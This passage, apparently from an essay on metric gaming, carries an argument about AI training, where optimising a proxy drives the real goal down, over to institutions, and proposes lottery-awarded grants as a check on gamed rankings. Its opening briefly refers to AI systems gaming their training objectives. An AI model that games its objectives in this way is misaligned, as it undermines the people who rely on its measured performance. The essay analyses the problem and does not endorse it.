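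Their argument is about training AI systems, and it may not carry over to institutions, partly because many institutional decisions have a limited downside. In the mathematics, the real goal can fall without limit, but an employer who picks the worst programmer on a website loses about $110. Many such losses would be expensive, but a catastrophe would require decisions where a single mistake could do enormous damage, or where the same mistake affected almost everything at once.

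Stronger AI would also help the defenders. Leading models already detect nearly all machine-written text when nobody has tried to disguise it, and they could check more data and references than human reviewers can. Which side gains more probably depends on the metric. It is easy to check whether a cited paper exists, but confirming that an experiment happened may still require someone to visit the laboratory.

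The known cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can measure gaming only where they have some uncorrupted evidence. A case that fully met the fourth condition would look like a success, so it wouldn't appear in a list of gamed metrics. The lack of such cases is therefore less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

Institutions could reduce this uncertainty by copying the way developers detect overfitting. A funder could award 5% of its grants by lottery among all eligible applications, without telling the winners how they were chosen. Ten years later, specialists could compare the results with those of its normal grants. If the lottery projects turned out equally good, the funder's ranking of applications would have become useless, and if they turned out better, it would be doing harm. The specialists would have to judge the research itself, because the number of papers it produced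 can also be gamed.
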